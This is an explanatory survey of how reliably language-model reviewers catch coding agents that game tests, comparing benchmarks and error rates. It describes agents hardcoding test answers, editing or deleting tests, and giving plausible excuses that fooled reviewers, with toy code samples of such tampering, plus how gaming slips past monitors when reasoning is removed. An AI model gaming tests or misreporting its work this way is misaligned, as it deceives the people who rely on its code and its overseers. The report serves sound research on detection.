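# How reliable language-model reviewers are at auditing code against long specifications

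## What a code reviewer is asked to decide and how its errors are counted

Code review means reading a program written by someone else to find mistakes before it goes into use. For decades other programmers did this work, but software teams now also give it to large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. In October 2025, OpenAI's review model alone handled more than 100,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code) a day from outside the company, according to Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. From here on, a *reviewer* is a language model that reads code, and sometimes the record of how an author produced it, and gives a verdict.

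The reviewer decides whether a program complies with its *specification*, the text that states what the program must do. A specification consists of individual *requirements*, and a program complies only if it meets all of them. Suppose a function, a named piece of code that turns an input into an output, must take a year and return the number of days in February. The first requirement is to return 29 if the year is divisible by 4 and 28 otherwise. The second makes an exception for years divisible by 100, which have 28 days. The third makes an exception to the second for years divisible by 400, which have 29.

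Programmers usually check such a function with a *test suite*, a set of small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected answers:

```python
assert february_days(2023) == 28
assert february_days(2024) == 29
assert february_days(2000) == 29
```

The following version passes all three tests (`year % 4` is the remainder when one divides the year by 4):

```python
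def february_days(year):
    return 29 if year % 4 == 0 else 28
```

It also returns 29 for 1900, which had 28 days. The programmer forgot the second requirement, and so did whoever wrote the tests.

A test suite checks a program's behaviour in only a few cases, while a specification covers every case. The longer the specification, the more combinations of features there are to test. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, give the example of a database whose tests try each query command separately, while a real user puts several commands into one query. Tests can also fail a correct program because they require a particular function name or the exact wording of an error message, as Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*.

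These gaps matter more when the author of the code is a *coding agent*, a language model with access to a computer, which reads files, runs commands, edits code, runs the tests and tries again. The record of its messages, commands and edits is the *transcript*. Developers often give the agent the tests as its target, and during training it may be rewarded for passing them. *The Verification Horizon*, by the group behind the Qwen models (Qwen Team, 2026), argues that every test suite is only a stand-in for what people want, and that training a model to pass it widens the difference between the two.

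### Test gaming

An agent can get the tests to pass without doing what the specification asks. That is *test gaming*; much of the literature calls it "reward hacking" or "cheating". In *special-casing*, the program recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers:

```python
def february_days(year):
    if year in (2000, 2024):
        return 29
    return 28
```

All three tests pass. The function also happens to be right for 2025, 2026 and 2027, and it goes wrong in 2028. In *test tampering*, the agent leaves the function broken and changes the tests, or the code that runs them:

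```python
def february_days(year):
    return 28

assert february_days(2023) == 28
assert february_days(2024) == 28   # was 29
assert february_days(2000) == 28   # was 29
```

Deleting the last two lines would have served as well.

Two rarer methods fit neither description neatly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) reports both in transcripts of agents working on tasks whose tests contradict the specification. In one, the function returns an object defined to be equal to whatever the test compares it with. In the other, the function keeps a record between calls. For example, a version of `february_days` that counts its calls and returns 28 the first time and 29 the next two would pass the suite above without using the year.

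The line between gaming and poor work is a matter of judgement, and researchers draw it in different places. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) counts hardcoded answers as reward hacking, including code that reads the answers out of the test file, along with most changes to the test files. It separately classes some programs as "heuristic solutions", such as one that solves small inputs properly and returns 0 for every large one because 0 is usually right. Zhao and colleagues use "reward hacking" much more broadly, for any drop in a program's pass rate from the tests the agent saw to the tests it did not see. Most of that drop comes from features that work alone but fail together, which they do not regard as deliberate. The two groups' rates of "reward hacking" are therefore not comparable.

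An agent can misbehave and still deliver a correct program. The Qwen Team count retrieving the original, human-written fix from the internet as a form of reward hacking, but a program obtained that way may meet its specification. Gabor and colleagues report a case in which Google's Gemini edited the test script before its last test run and then submitted a solution that was correct according to the original script. An audit of finished software needs to determine whether the program complies, which is a separate question from whether the agent gamed the tests. Evidence of gaming is a good reason to doubt compliance, but it does not prove that the program fails to comply.

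### What the reviewer sees and what it returns

A reviewer given only the code can look for crashes and suspicious constants but can't judge whether the code meets its specification, so most experiments supply the specification too. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, supply a short requirement and a program, allow no execution, and ask for a yes or a no. Gabor and colleagues supply the problem statement and the final solution file. The reviewer then can't see test tampering, because the altered tests are in a different file, so Gabor and colleagues run a separate check for edits to the test files.

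A full transcript shows the tampering, but it also includes the agent's own account of what it did, which may be persuasive but wrong. Zhong and colleagues give their reviewer the whole transcript and ask it for a one-word answer, "cheating" or "legit".

With the fullest access, a reviewer can explore the whole repository (all the project's files) and run code. Trębacz and colleagues compared this with the older practice of showing only the *diff*, the lines that a change adds or removes. With repository access and execution, a GPT-5 model caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. An accuracy figure therefore applies to a model with particular inputs and instructions. The instructions can matter a good deal. Zhong and colleagues told their reviewer to answer "cheating" whenever it was unsure, which will tend to reduce missed cases and increase false accusations.

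Reviewers also differ in what they return. A verdict on the whole program is simple to score and of little help to whoever has to repair it. The alternative is one verdict per requirement. In the method of Gerek and colleagues, an agent first explores the repository and writes a list of criteria, each with a weight from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (must have). A second model, with no tools, then marks each criterion as met or unmet for a given change. The score is the weighted share of criteria met:

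$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$ and $s_i$ is 1 if the change meets it and 0 if not. Suppose the first February requirement has weight 3 and the two exceptions have weight 2 each. The version that forgot the second requirement scores $(3 + 2)/7$, or about 0.71. A whole-program reviewer should simply reject it.

Gerek and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error in itemised verdicts. The list may omit a requirement or include one the task never imposed, or the model may misjudge an item that belongs on the list. A missing requirement is easy to overlook because it gets no verdict.

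### Counting the errors

Experimenters score a reviewer by comparing each verdict with a *reference label*, the verdict they treat as true. Let $C$ be the number of violating programs the reviewer rejects (caught), $M$ the number of violating programs it passes (missed), $A$ the number of compliant programs it rejects (false alarms), and $P$ the number of compliant programs it passes.

$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{M}{C+M} \qquad \text{false-alarm rate} = \frac{A}{A+P} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{C}{C+A}$$

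The miss rate is the share of violating programs that get through. The false-alarm rate is the share of compliant programs that the reviewer rejects, and precision is the share of its alarms that are right. Many papers report *recall*, also called sensitivity, which is 1 minus the miss rate. F1 combines precision and recall in one number:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2C}{2C + M + A}$$

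Some papers compute *macro F1*, the average of two F1 scores, one with violating programs as the class to find and one with compliant programs.

Suppose two reviewers read the same ten programs, of which five violate their specification and five comply.

| | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Violating programs rejected ($C$) | 4 | 2 |
| Violating programs passed ($M$) | 1 | 3 |
| Compliant programs rejected ($A$) | 3 | 1 |
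| Compliant programs passed ($P$) | 2 | 4 |
| Miss rate | 20% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate | 60% | 20% |
| Precision | 57% | 67% |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Macro F1 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Reviewers 1 and 2 have the same macro F1, but Reviewer 2 approves three times as many bad programs. Plain F1 can also mislead, because a reviewer that rejected all ten programs without reading them would score 0.67, the same as Reviewer 1.

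Precision depends on how common violations are. If Reviewer 2 kept its two error rates on a batch of 100 programs with only 10 violators, it would catch 4 of them and wrongly reject 18 compliant programs, and its precision would fall from 67% to 18%. The miss rate and the false-alarm rate do not depend on how common violations are, though they can change with the kind of program and the kind of fault. This report therefore uses these two rates from here on, wherever a source gives enough information to calculate them.

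One can compute the same rates over requirements instead of programs, and the results may look very different. If a program violates three requirements and the reviewer notices one, the reviewer has rightly rejected the program but missed two thirds of the violations. Reviewers that return a score have no miss rate until a cut-off is chosen, so Gerek and colleagues report a ranking measure, AUROC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen change that passes the tests scores higher than a randomly chosen one that fails them, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ordering.

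A reviewer that raises fewer false alarms usually misses more defects. Trębacz and colleagues adjusted this trade-off through the reviewers' instructions, which ranged from reporting only certain and critical problems to sharing as many findings as possible. They chose to accept more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms. They judge a finding by its expected value, which is the chance that it is correct times the cost it saves, minus the cost of having a person check it, minus the chance that it is wrong times the cost of a false alarm. Their choice makes sense for everyday programming, where developers who switch off a tool because it raises too many false alarms get nothing from it. Where a missed defect could injure a patient, the same formula would justify many more false alarms.

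Published error terms can mislead anyone comparing studies. Jin and Chen treat correct code as the "positive" class, so their "false negative" is the rejection of a correct program, while in most work on test gaming it is a missed violation. The "Detection Rate" used with TRACE, a collection of transcripts for testing reviewers, is even more misleading. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) define it as a macro F1 score, but their introduction states that the best model detects 63% of all hacks. Zhao and colleagues repeat the figure as though it were the share of hacks caught. A miss rate can't be recovered from a macro F1 score, as the two reviewers in the table above show.

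| Source | Term in the source | Equivalent here |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen | false negative rate | false-alarm rate |
| Jin and Chen | false positive rate | miss rate |
| Gabor and colleagues | false negative | a miss |
| Zhong and colleagues | detection rate | 1 minus miss rate |
| Deshpande and colleagues | Detection Rate | macro F1 (no conversion possible) |
| Trębacz and colleagues | recall | 1 minus miss rate, on known issues |
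| The Qwen Team | false positive (of a test suite) | a wrong program that passes the tests |

### Where the reference label comes from

Every one of these rates takes the reference label as given. Researchers obtain it in three main ways.

Researchers can build cases whose right answer is known before the reviewer starts. Jin and Chen pair a correct program with a faulty version of it. Zhong and colleagues alter the tests so that they contradict the specification, and any program that passes must then violate it. Such labels cover only the faults or conflicts that someone thought to build in, which may be easier or harder to spot than those that arise by themselves. Cases labelled compliant can also contain violations. Zhong and colleagues used runs on the unaltered tasks as their compliant cases. When they read some of the runs that the reviewer had flagged, most turned out to contain real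 gaming, so the flag rate on the unaltered tasks is only an upper limit on the false-alarm rate.

*Held-out tests*, which the author of the code never saw, are a second source. They expose most special-casing, since a program that has memorised the visible answers has none for new inputs. But a finite suite can't certify full compliance, as Zhao and colleagues concede about their own, and it can also fail correct programs. Gabor and colleagues saw both problems. Three heuristic solutions passed every held-out test, and some legitimate attempts failed one because they were slow or overlooked an unusual case. Tests that reject correct programs may be common in widely used benchmarks. OpenAI audited the 27.6% of tasks that were hardest for models in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from real Python projects. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had faulty tests that rejected correct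 solutions, though this is weak evidence about the easier tasks. OpenAI later reviewed the successor benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and judged roughly 30% of its tasks to be flawed, as The Decoder reported. If a reviewer rightly approves a program that a faulty test rejects, the results will count the approval as a missed violation.

The third source is *human experts* who read the code. They can judge intentions that tests don't capture, but they are slow, so they rarely read everything. Gabor and colleagues reviewed 27 submissions by hand, mainly those that a model or another automated check had flagged, and assumed that the submissions their models had marked as legitimate were free of reward hacking. A reward-hacking program that passed every automated check would therefore count as compliant, so any miss rate calculated from such data is a lower limit. Trębacz and colleagues describe a related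 difficulty with test sets built from problems that people have already found. When the reviewer reports something new, the labels don't show whether the defect is real, so a person has to check.

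## Experiments on how often reviewers miss gamed tests

Several groups have measured how often reviewers notice gamed tests, and their results range from no misses to scores worse than chance. Much of the spread comes from differences in how the groups obtained their gamed programs and what they let the reviewers read.

### Tasks that no honest program can pass

ImpossibleBench, published in October 2025, starts from two existing sets of programming tasks. LiveCodeBench consists of contest problems, each solved in a single file. In the repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the agent must find its way through many files. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 alter the tests in one of two ways. A *one-off* alteration changes a single expected answer. A *conflicting* alteration keeps the original test and adds a copy with a different answer. For the February function, the two would look like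 this:

```python
# one-off: the expected answer is now wrong
assert february_days(2023) == 29

# conflicting: the same call must give two answers
assert february_days(2023) == 28
assert february_days(2023) == 29
```

The agent gets the specification and the altered tests, and is told not to modify the tests. It can make up to ten submissions and gets feedback after each. The specification takes priority over the tests, so an honest agent either fails them or stops and explains why. An agent that passes has gamed the tests, so detecting this doesn't require reading its transcript.

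The proof holds only if the alterations are sound. For SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues ran each altered test against the original human fix and the unrepaired code, and discarded the test if either passed. This removed 8.8% of the one-off alterations and 3.4% of the conflicting ones, leaving 349 tasks of each kind. They did not check the 103 LiveCodeBench tasks because that benchmark has no standard solutions.

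A pass proves that the agent gamed the tests, but it doesn't always prove that the program is wrong. Zhong and colleagues describe a run in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 correctly repaired a bug in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. It then found that an altered test required something that could not be true, and it disobeyed its instructions by reversing the test. The Claude agents and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder gamed the tests mainly by editing them, which accounted for more than 79% of their gamed passes on the SWE-bench tasks with conflicting tests. Gabor and colleagues object that correcting a wrong test is arguably what a user would want. Some of the misses counted below may therefore have been harmless to anyone who cares only about the finished code.

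The reviewers were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, both from May 2025. They read full transcripts of runs that had passed an impossible task.

| Tasks | Gamed transcripts | Reviewer | Detected | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (single file) | 193 | Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 | 86–89% | 11–14% |
| SWE-bench (many files) | 2,371 | Sonnet 4 | 42–50% | 50–58% |
| SWE-bench (many files) | 2,371 | Opus 4 | 57–65% | 35–43% |

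The paper's introduction gives a range of 42 to 65% for the SWE-bench tasks, which combines the results for Sonnet 4 (42 to 50%) and Opus 4 (up to 65%). Each reviewer has a range, presumably because there are two kinds of alteration. Even at the better end of its range, Sonnet 4 failed to flag about 1,200 gamed transcripts.

It did so with instructions that leaned heavily towards detection. They asked for a verdict of "cheating" in doubtful cases, ruled out any excuse for editing tests, and warned that an agent might claim to be maintaining backward compatibility, which means keeping old uses of the software working. Agents made that claim, and the reviewers sometimes accepted it. One task was to make Django, a web framework, use new names for two database options in place of outdated ones. The altered test required the outdated name to take priority when a user supplied both. Claude Opus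 4.1, the agent, first wrote the correct version, but when that failed the test, it reversed the priority and cited backward compatibility. Opus 4, the reviewer, passed the change because the program supported both the old and new names.

Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether the agent had invented the excuse or misunderstood the task. A human reviewer might also have accepted it, because programmers often keep old option names working, and only a close reading of this request shows that the order of priority was wrong. The missed cases that Zhong and colleagues describe are broadly like this one, in that the program contradicts its specification and the agent gives a plausible engineering reason for it.

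Other agents made the reviewer's work easier by disclosing what they had done. One wrote in its closing message that it had added special handling for a named test, and the agent in the scikit-learn case said it had changed the test. A miss rate measured on transcripts therefore depends partly on how many agents disclose such changes.

To estimate false alarms, Zhong and colleagues also gave the reviewers 2,300 successful transcripts from unaltered SWE-bench tasks and 550 from unaltered LiveCodeBench tasks. Some of these runs contain gaming too. If their share is $g$, the reviewer's miss rate is $m$ and its false-alarm rate is $a$, then the share of runs it flags is

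$$f = g(1-m) + (1-g)\,a$$

Suppose a reviewer flags 10% of all runs, 5% of all runs contain gaming, and the reviewer misses half of the gamed runs. The false-alarm rate is then about 8%. As long as the reviewer flags gamed runs more often than honest ones, $a$ is at most $f$, but calculating how far below $f$ it is requires knowing $g$.

### Contest problems with a human check

In EvilGenie, which Gabor and colleagues revised in May 2026, it is usually possible to solve a problem without gaming the tests. The benchmark has 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench. For each one, the agent works in a folder that contains the problem statement, a solution template, a test script and most of the test cases, all of which it can edit. The benchmark holds out the remaining test cases, which make up 30% of the total, up to ten.

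Nine of the problems are *ambiguous*. Their tests accept only one of several valid answers or contain a case that breaks the problem's rules, so an agent may be unable to pass without hardcoding. On the other 145, the statement and the tests agree.

Gabor and colleagues scored seven reviewers on 308 programs. Two agents, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4, each wrote one program per problem. The reviewers saw the problem statement and the final program, but not the tests or the transcript. Human readers confirmed 12 of the programs as gamed.

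| Reviewer | Misses, unambiguous problems | False alarms, unambiguous problems | Misses, ambiguous problems | False alarms, ambiguous problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 (new) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

On the unambiguous problems, three of the reviewers missed nothing, and Gabor and colleagues call reviewers "highly effective" there. The number of cases is too small to establish that. Suppose a reviewer's true miss rate is $m$. The chance that it catches all of $n$ independent cases is $(1-m)^n$. The largest miss rate that would still produce a clean record one time in twenty is the upper limit at 95% confidence:

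$$(1-m)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For $n = 12$ this gives 0.22, so a reviewer that caught all 12 gamed programs might still miss up to 22% of such programs in the long run.

The clean records rest on even fewer cases, because most of the gaming took place on ambiguous problems. The paper's breakdown by agent shows only four hardcoded solutions on unambiguous problems, one by Codex and three by Claude Code, and seven on ambiguous problems. That makes 11 in total, not 12, and the number of programs each reviewer flagged also fits 11 better. For $n = 4$, the upper limit on the miss rate is 53%. A reviewer that missed half of all gamed programs would still catch all four about 6% of the time.

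Over all the problems in EvilGenie, GPT-5 missed 2 of the 12 confirmed cases, or 17%. The 95% upper limit on its true miss rate is 44%, the rate at which a reviewer would miss two or fewer of 12 cases one time in twenty. That limit is slightly above Opus 4's miss rate on the SWE-bench tasks in ImpossibleBench. So although the two studies give very different impressions of reviewers, EvilGenie has too few cases to rule out the worse figure. A reviewer would have to check 59 gamed programs without a miss to bring the limit down to 5%, and 299 to bring it down to 1%.

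This calculation also assumes that the researchers know about every gamed program, but apart from some spot checks they read only programs that an automated check had flagged. If four more gamed programs on unambiguous problems had escaped every check, GPT-5's recorded miss rate on those problems would still be zero, but its true miss rate would be four out of eight. Gabor and colleagues think it unlikely that many such programs exist. That is plausible for short contest solutions, since a gamed program would have to pass the held-out tests as well as escape the reviewers.

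Adding reviewers helps less if they all overlook the same things. Shetty and Jain (2025) built a detector for GSO, a benchmark in which agents try to make code run faster. The detector gives GPT-5 the tests, an expert's solution and the agent's solution, then takes the majority of several independent verdicts. They tuned it by checking hundreds of the hacks it had reported, which can reveal false alarms but not hacks that GPT-5 missed in most of its verdicts.

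GPT-5's two misses in EvilGenie were both programs written for a problem with an incorrect test case. The reviewer couldn't see the tests, so code written to satisfy the incorrect case looked like an ordinary mistake. Two of its false alarms were equally arguable. The programs calculated the right number and then hardcoded how many decimals to print, because the tests required it. Gabor and colleagues also compare their figures with those from a study of GPT-5 on longer and more complex tasks by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR reported the same miss rate, 16.7%, but a higher false-alarm rate, 4.6% compared with 1% in EvilGenie.

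### Held-out tests as a detector

EvilGenie also tested whether held-out tests could detect gaming without a reviewer. Gabor and colleagues flagged every program that passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Across the two agents above and a third, Google's Gemini CLI, this rule flagged 14 programs. Seven were gamed, three were heuristic solutions, and four were honest attempts, of which three were too slow and one overlooked an unusual case.

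According to the paper's tables, the rule caught six of the 11 gamed programs by Codex and Claude Code. Three of the five it missed had already failed the visible tests because the agent had hardcoded only some of the answers, and no audit would accept a program that fails those tests. The other two passed every test, including the held-out ones. Both were solutions to ambiguous problems, where the tests themselves are unreliable.

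On this evidence, a reviewer finds more gaming than held-out tests do, but held-out tests stop nearly all the gamed programs that an auditor might have approved. The tests do worse with heuristic solutions, three of which passed. They are cheaper than a reviewer and less vulnerable to *prompt injection*, text planted in the material under review to steer the verdict. Gabor and colleagues suggest running the tests first and sending fewer programs to the reviewer. Hiding tests also prevents gaming. When Zhong and colleagues hid all the tests from their agents, gamed passes fell almost to zero, though the agents also solved fewer of the unaltered tasks.

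Held-out tests help only if they cover the behaviour in question, which is harder to achieve for the large programs that Zhao and colleagues study. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) instead adds forbidden shortcuts, such as a hidden solution or readable tests, to 89 command-line tasks and records whether the agent opens them. Every alarm corresponds to a real access, so nobody has to judge whether the agent cheated. Agents can also cheat without using the planted shortcuts, so the benchmark's rates are lower limits.

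### Transcripts written to order

Gaming that occurs naturally can be rare. Gabor and colleagues found only a dozen cases in 308 programs, even though their setup invited it. Deshpande and colleagues instead had a model write the cases for TRACE, a dataset released in January 2026. It contains 517 transcripts of a user working with a coding agent, averaging about 26 messages each. The agent commits at least one of 54 kinds of hack in 268 of them, and the other 249 are benign.

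Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the user's requests, the agent's replies and the simulated output of the agent's commands. It was instructed to write hacks that emerge gradually, take careful reading to find and seem unintended by the agent. For each benign transcript, it started from a particular kind of hack and wrote a hack-free conversation where a reader needs some effort to rule out that hack. Three software engineers then read the transcripts and accepted about 81%.

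TRACE's 54 kinds of hacks go well beyond test gaming. Besides special-casing and deleted tests, they include excessive comments, needlessly slow algorithms and solutions copied from the web. Some of these would not matter to an audit, since a program with too many comments may still meet its specification.

GPT-5.2, the best of the six reviewers, scored 45% when it judged transcripts one at a time and 63% when it compared several. Both figures are macro F1 scores, not the share of hacks caught. If Deshpande and colleagues calculated the 45% score over the whole set, tossing a coin for each transcript would have scored higher, at about 50%. A reviewer could score 45% by raising no false alarms but missing about 88% of the hacks, or by catching every hack but wrongly flagging about 89% of the benign transcripts.

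GPT-5.2 probably missed well over half of the hacks when it read transcripts one at a time. Its score alone doesn't establish this, but other results in the paper suggest a high miss rate. Claude Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms but found very few hacks, and the three best reviewers, including GPT-5.2, unanimously flagged only 3.5% of the benign transcripts.

Comparing transcripts helped every reviewer. Opus 4.5 gained the most, 34 percentage points in batches of ten. But part of the gain may come from the wording of the task, because Deshpande and colleagues told the reviewer to find the outliers among multiple transcripts even when it had only one to read. A prompt written for a single transcript might have done better than 45%. An auditor with only one program to judge can't use the batch method.

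#### Visible hacks and hacks that need context

Deshpande and colleagues separate *syntactic* hacks, such as deleting a test, which leave visible traces in the code, from *semantic* hacks, which a reader can recognise only by knowing what the user wanted. An example of a semantic hack is code that scores well on a quality measure without being well designed. The reviewers scored between 0.6 and 0.95 on the syntactic categories and between 0 and 0.4 on the semantic ones.

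These scores measure whether the reviewer described the right kind of hack, counting only the transcripts in which it had detected one. The gap is therefore in diagnosis, and it doesn't directly show how many hacks of each kind the reviewer missed. Test tampering and special-casing are both in the easier group.

Deshpande and colleagues report that humans did well on both groups. The engineers rated the average difficulty 2.5 on a scale where 2 means a few minutes of reading and 3 means about 15 minutes. But the comparison favours humans, because human readers also supplied the reference labels. The set excludes transcripts that they rejected or strongly disagreed about, so it contains mainly cases that people can settle.

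To find out why the reviewers went wrong, Deshpande and colleagues read 34 transcripts for each model. Some reviewers passed a hack because the user in the transcript had accepted the work, some because the agent had been open about its shortcut, and some because they took the hack for merely poor engineering. The first two errors resemble the Django case, in which the reviewer also relied on what someone had said about the code. To counter this reliance, *Hodoscope* (2026) instructs its reviewer to disregard the agent's justifications and evaluate what the code does. When the reviewers in Deshpande and colleagues' study were right, they had usually quoted a specific line and worked out its consequences, for example that a test compared a value with itself and would always pass.

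#### Whether staged cases resemble natural ones

The engineers rated the transcripts 2.96 out of 3 for realism, so the staged cases at least look like real work to people who use coding agents. They also cover far more kinds of hack than the natural collections do. But they may not be typical. A single model wrote all of them under instructions to be subtle, and an automatic filter then checked that the hacks were detectable, so their difficulty depends more on those choices than on how coding agents usually behave. The natural gaming in ImpossibleBench included plainly edited tests, hardcoded values with explanatory comments, and closing messages that described the trick. TRACE is therefore better evidence of which hacks confuse reviewers than of how many they would miss in practice.

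### Newer reviewers

Most of the models above date from 2025 or earlier. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 as a reviewer in April 2026 on a much larger collection of transcripts. They took command-line tasks from public benchmarks and told three agents (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) to look for ways to pass the checks without doing the work. The agents gamed 331 tasks, producing 3,632 transcripts. In 2,243 of these, the program passed every test but contained no meaningful logic. Another 2,352 transcripts, from ordinary successful runs, served as the compliant cases.

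GPT-5.4 gave each transcript a suspicion score from 0 to 1. Bercovich and colleagues set the cut-off so that it falsely flagged 5% of the compliant transcripts, and counted how many gamed ones scored above it. They did this for three versions of each gamed transcript: the original, one with the agent's reasoning rewritten to remove any open mention of hacking, and one with only the commands and their output.

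| Version of the gamed transcript | AUROC | Miss rate at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.97 | 18% |
| Open mentions of hacking removed | 0.95 | 38% |
| Commands and output only | 0.92 | 56% |

The miss rate triples, but the AUROC barely changes. AUROC averages over all cut-offs, including many that would produce too many false alarms to be usable, so it can be high even when the result at the cut-off that matters is poor.

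The 18% figure is probably optimistic for agents that game tests without being told to. An agent told to cheat will often discuss cheating in its reasoning, and the experiment shows how much the reviewer relies on that discussion. The compliant transcripts came from agents that had not been told to cheat, so GPT-5.4 may partly have been recognising agents that were looking for loopholes. Bercovich and colleagues had 1,216 transcripts of agents that solved the task honestly despite being told to cheat, but did not use them as the compliant cases. The labels are also less reliable than in ImpossibleBench, because a language model classified the transcripts and people only spot-checked them.

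The compliant transcripts have the same average suspicion score in all three comparisons, so Bercovich and colleagues evidently removed the agent's reasoning only from the gamed transcripts. In an audit without access to that reasoning, both kinds of transcript would lack it, and the error rates could be higher or lower than the figures reported for the test without reasoning.

*Truthgate* (2026) reports the best result so far on detecting unprompted gaming. Its agents, all Anthropic's Claude models, worked on impossible tasks of the one-off kind. The reviewer caught all 55 cases of cheating in a comparison that also included 202 honest passes. By the formula above, the upper limit on the miss rate is 5.3%, which is much tighter than the limit from EvilGenie.

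The reviewer in *Truthgate* also caught all 55 when it read only the agent's final report instead of the full record. *Truthgate* had predicted a drop of at least 30 percentage points. A reader of the report alone can't inspect the code or the commands, so the agents must largely have disclosed what they had done. The result is therefore evidence that a reviewer can recognise an admission, but much weaker evidence that it can catch agents that keep quiet or offer an excuse. Claude Sonnet also cheated less when the prompt said that an AI reviewer would check the transcript for cheating, on 8 of 60 tasks instead of 22.

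Other recent benchmarks use new reviewers to measure agents. *BAITBENCH* (2026) reports that agents gamed 57% of its machine-learning tasks, based on the verdicts of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. That figure includes any errors the two models made, whether they missed gaming or saw it where there was none. *Incident-Arena* (2026) gave the same transcripts to several reviewers and found that they agreed more on how to rank the transcripts by suspiciousness than on how to categorize them. It also warns that agreement between reviewers is not evidence of accuracy.

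### Why the results differ

| Experiment | How the gaming arose | What the reviewer read | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvilGenie | Agents could edit or read the tests | Problem and final program | 2 of 12 (GPT-5) |
| ImpossibleBench, single file | Honest success was impossible | Full transcript | 11–14% |
| ImpossibleBench, many files | Honest success was impossible | Full transcript | 35–58% |
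| TRACE | A model wrote it to order | Full transcript | Unknown, probably high |
| Terminal Wrench | Researchers told agents to cheat | Full transcript | 18% at 5% false alarms |
| Terminal Wrench | Researchers told agents to cheat | Commands and output | 56% at 5% false alarms |
| Truthgate | Honest success was impossible | Full record, or final report only | 0 of 55 |

Task size has the clearest effect, because Zhong and colleagues changed it while keeping the reviewers and their instructions the same. An agent had up to 25 turns on a contest problem and up to 50 on a SWE-bench task, so reviewers had more to read for SWE-bench. The specifications also differ, since a contest problem defines the right output for every valid input, while a bug report leaves many gaps that an agent can fill with a convenient interpretation. The mix of gaming methods may also have differed between the two sets,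 so length alone may not account for the whole gap. Gabor and colleagues, whose good results come entirely from contest problems, accept that these are probably easier to review.

Seeing the agent's own account of its work can help a reviewer or mislead it. In Terminal Wrench the agent's reasoning exposed many hacks, and in Truthgate the final report was enough to expose them. In ImpossibleBench and TRACE, the agent's explanation persuaded some reviewers to pass code they should have rejected. EvilGenie's reviewers never saw an explanation, so it could neither help nor mislead them. To avoid being misled without losing useful evidence, an auditor could ask for one verdict on the code alone and another on the full transcript, and investigate when either is unfavourable. None of these experiments measured how well that would work, and it would raise the number of false alarms.

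Results also depend on how subtle the cases are, which is the hardest factor to compare because the studies share no scale for rating it. A reviewer can spot a copied list of answers in a 50-line program without knowing what the user intended, but needs that knowledge to spot a reversed priority between two option names. This may explain why older models such as GPT-4.1 did so well on EvilGenie's unambiguous problems while the newer GPT-5.2 struggled with TRACE.

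A reviewer's accuracy on one collection of programs is a poor guide to its accuracy on another, even a closely related one, because accuracy depends so much on the setting. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a model judge whose developers adjusted its instructions until it agreed with human labels on 80% of a sample of 15 directories. With the same instructions, it agreed on 51.9% of the full set of 54 repositories.

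## Correct and faulty programs checked against short requirements

The test-gaming experiments measure misses better than false alarms, because few of them include programs known to be correct. In their February 2026 paper, Jin and Chen used pairs of correct and faulty programs, which make it possible to measure both. The pairs cover more than 700 small Python tasks from three public benchmarks, and the reviewers judged the programs by reading alone.

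HumanEval supplies 164 of the tasks, each with a written description of one function. MBPP supplies most of the rest, usually with a one-sentence description. QuixBugs adds 40 classic algorithms with small defects. Faulty versions of the HumanEval and QuixBugs programs already existed. Jin and Chen created the faulty MBPP programs by joining the beginning of a faulty solution to the remainder of the correct one.

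### More explanation, more false alarms

Five models reviewed the programs under three prompts. The plain prompt asks only for a yes-or-no verdict. The second also asks for a short explanation after the verdict. The third asks for the verdict and, if it is no, an explanation and a corrected program. The cells below give the percentages for the three prompts in that order.

| Reviewer | Misses, HumanEval | False alarms, HumanEval | Misses, MBPP | False alarms, MBPP |
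|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.4 → 0 → 0 | 26.2 → 58.5 → 73.2 | 3.7 → 0 → near 0 | 35.9 → 74.1 → 87.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.4 → 1.2 → 0.6 | 26.2 → 34.1 → 36.0 | 6.6 → 6.9 → 5.4 | 58.5 → 55.7 → 62.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.5 → 7.3 → 5.5 | 25.6 → 23.2 → 34.1 | 10.3 → 11.1 → 7.7 | 34.7 → 35.1 → 39.6 |
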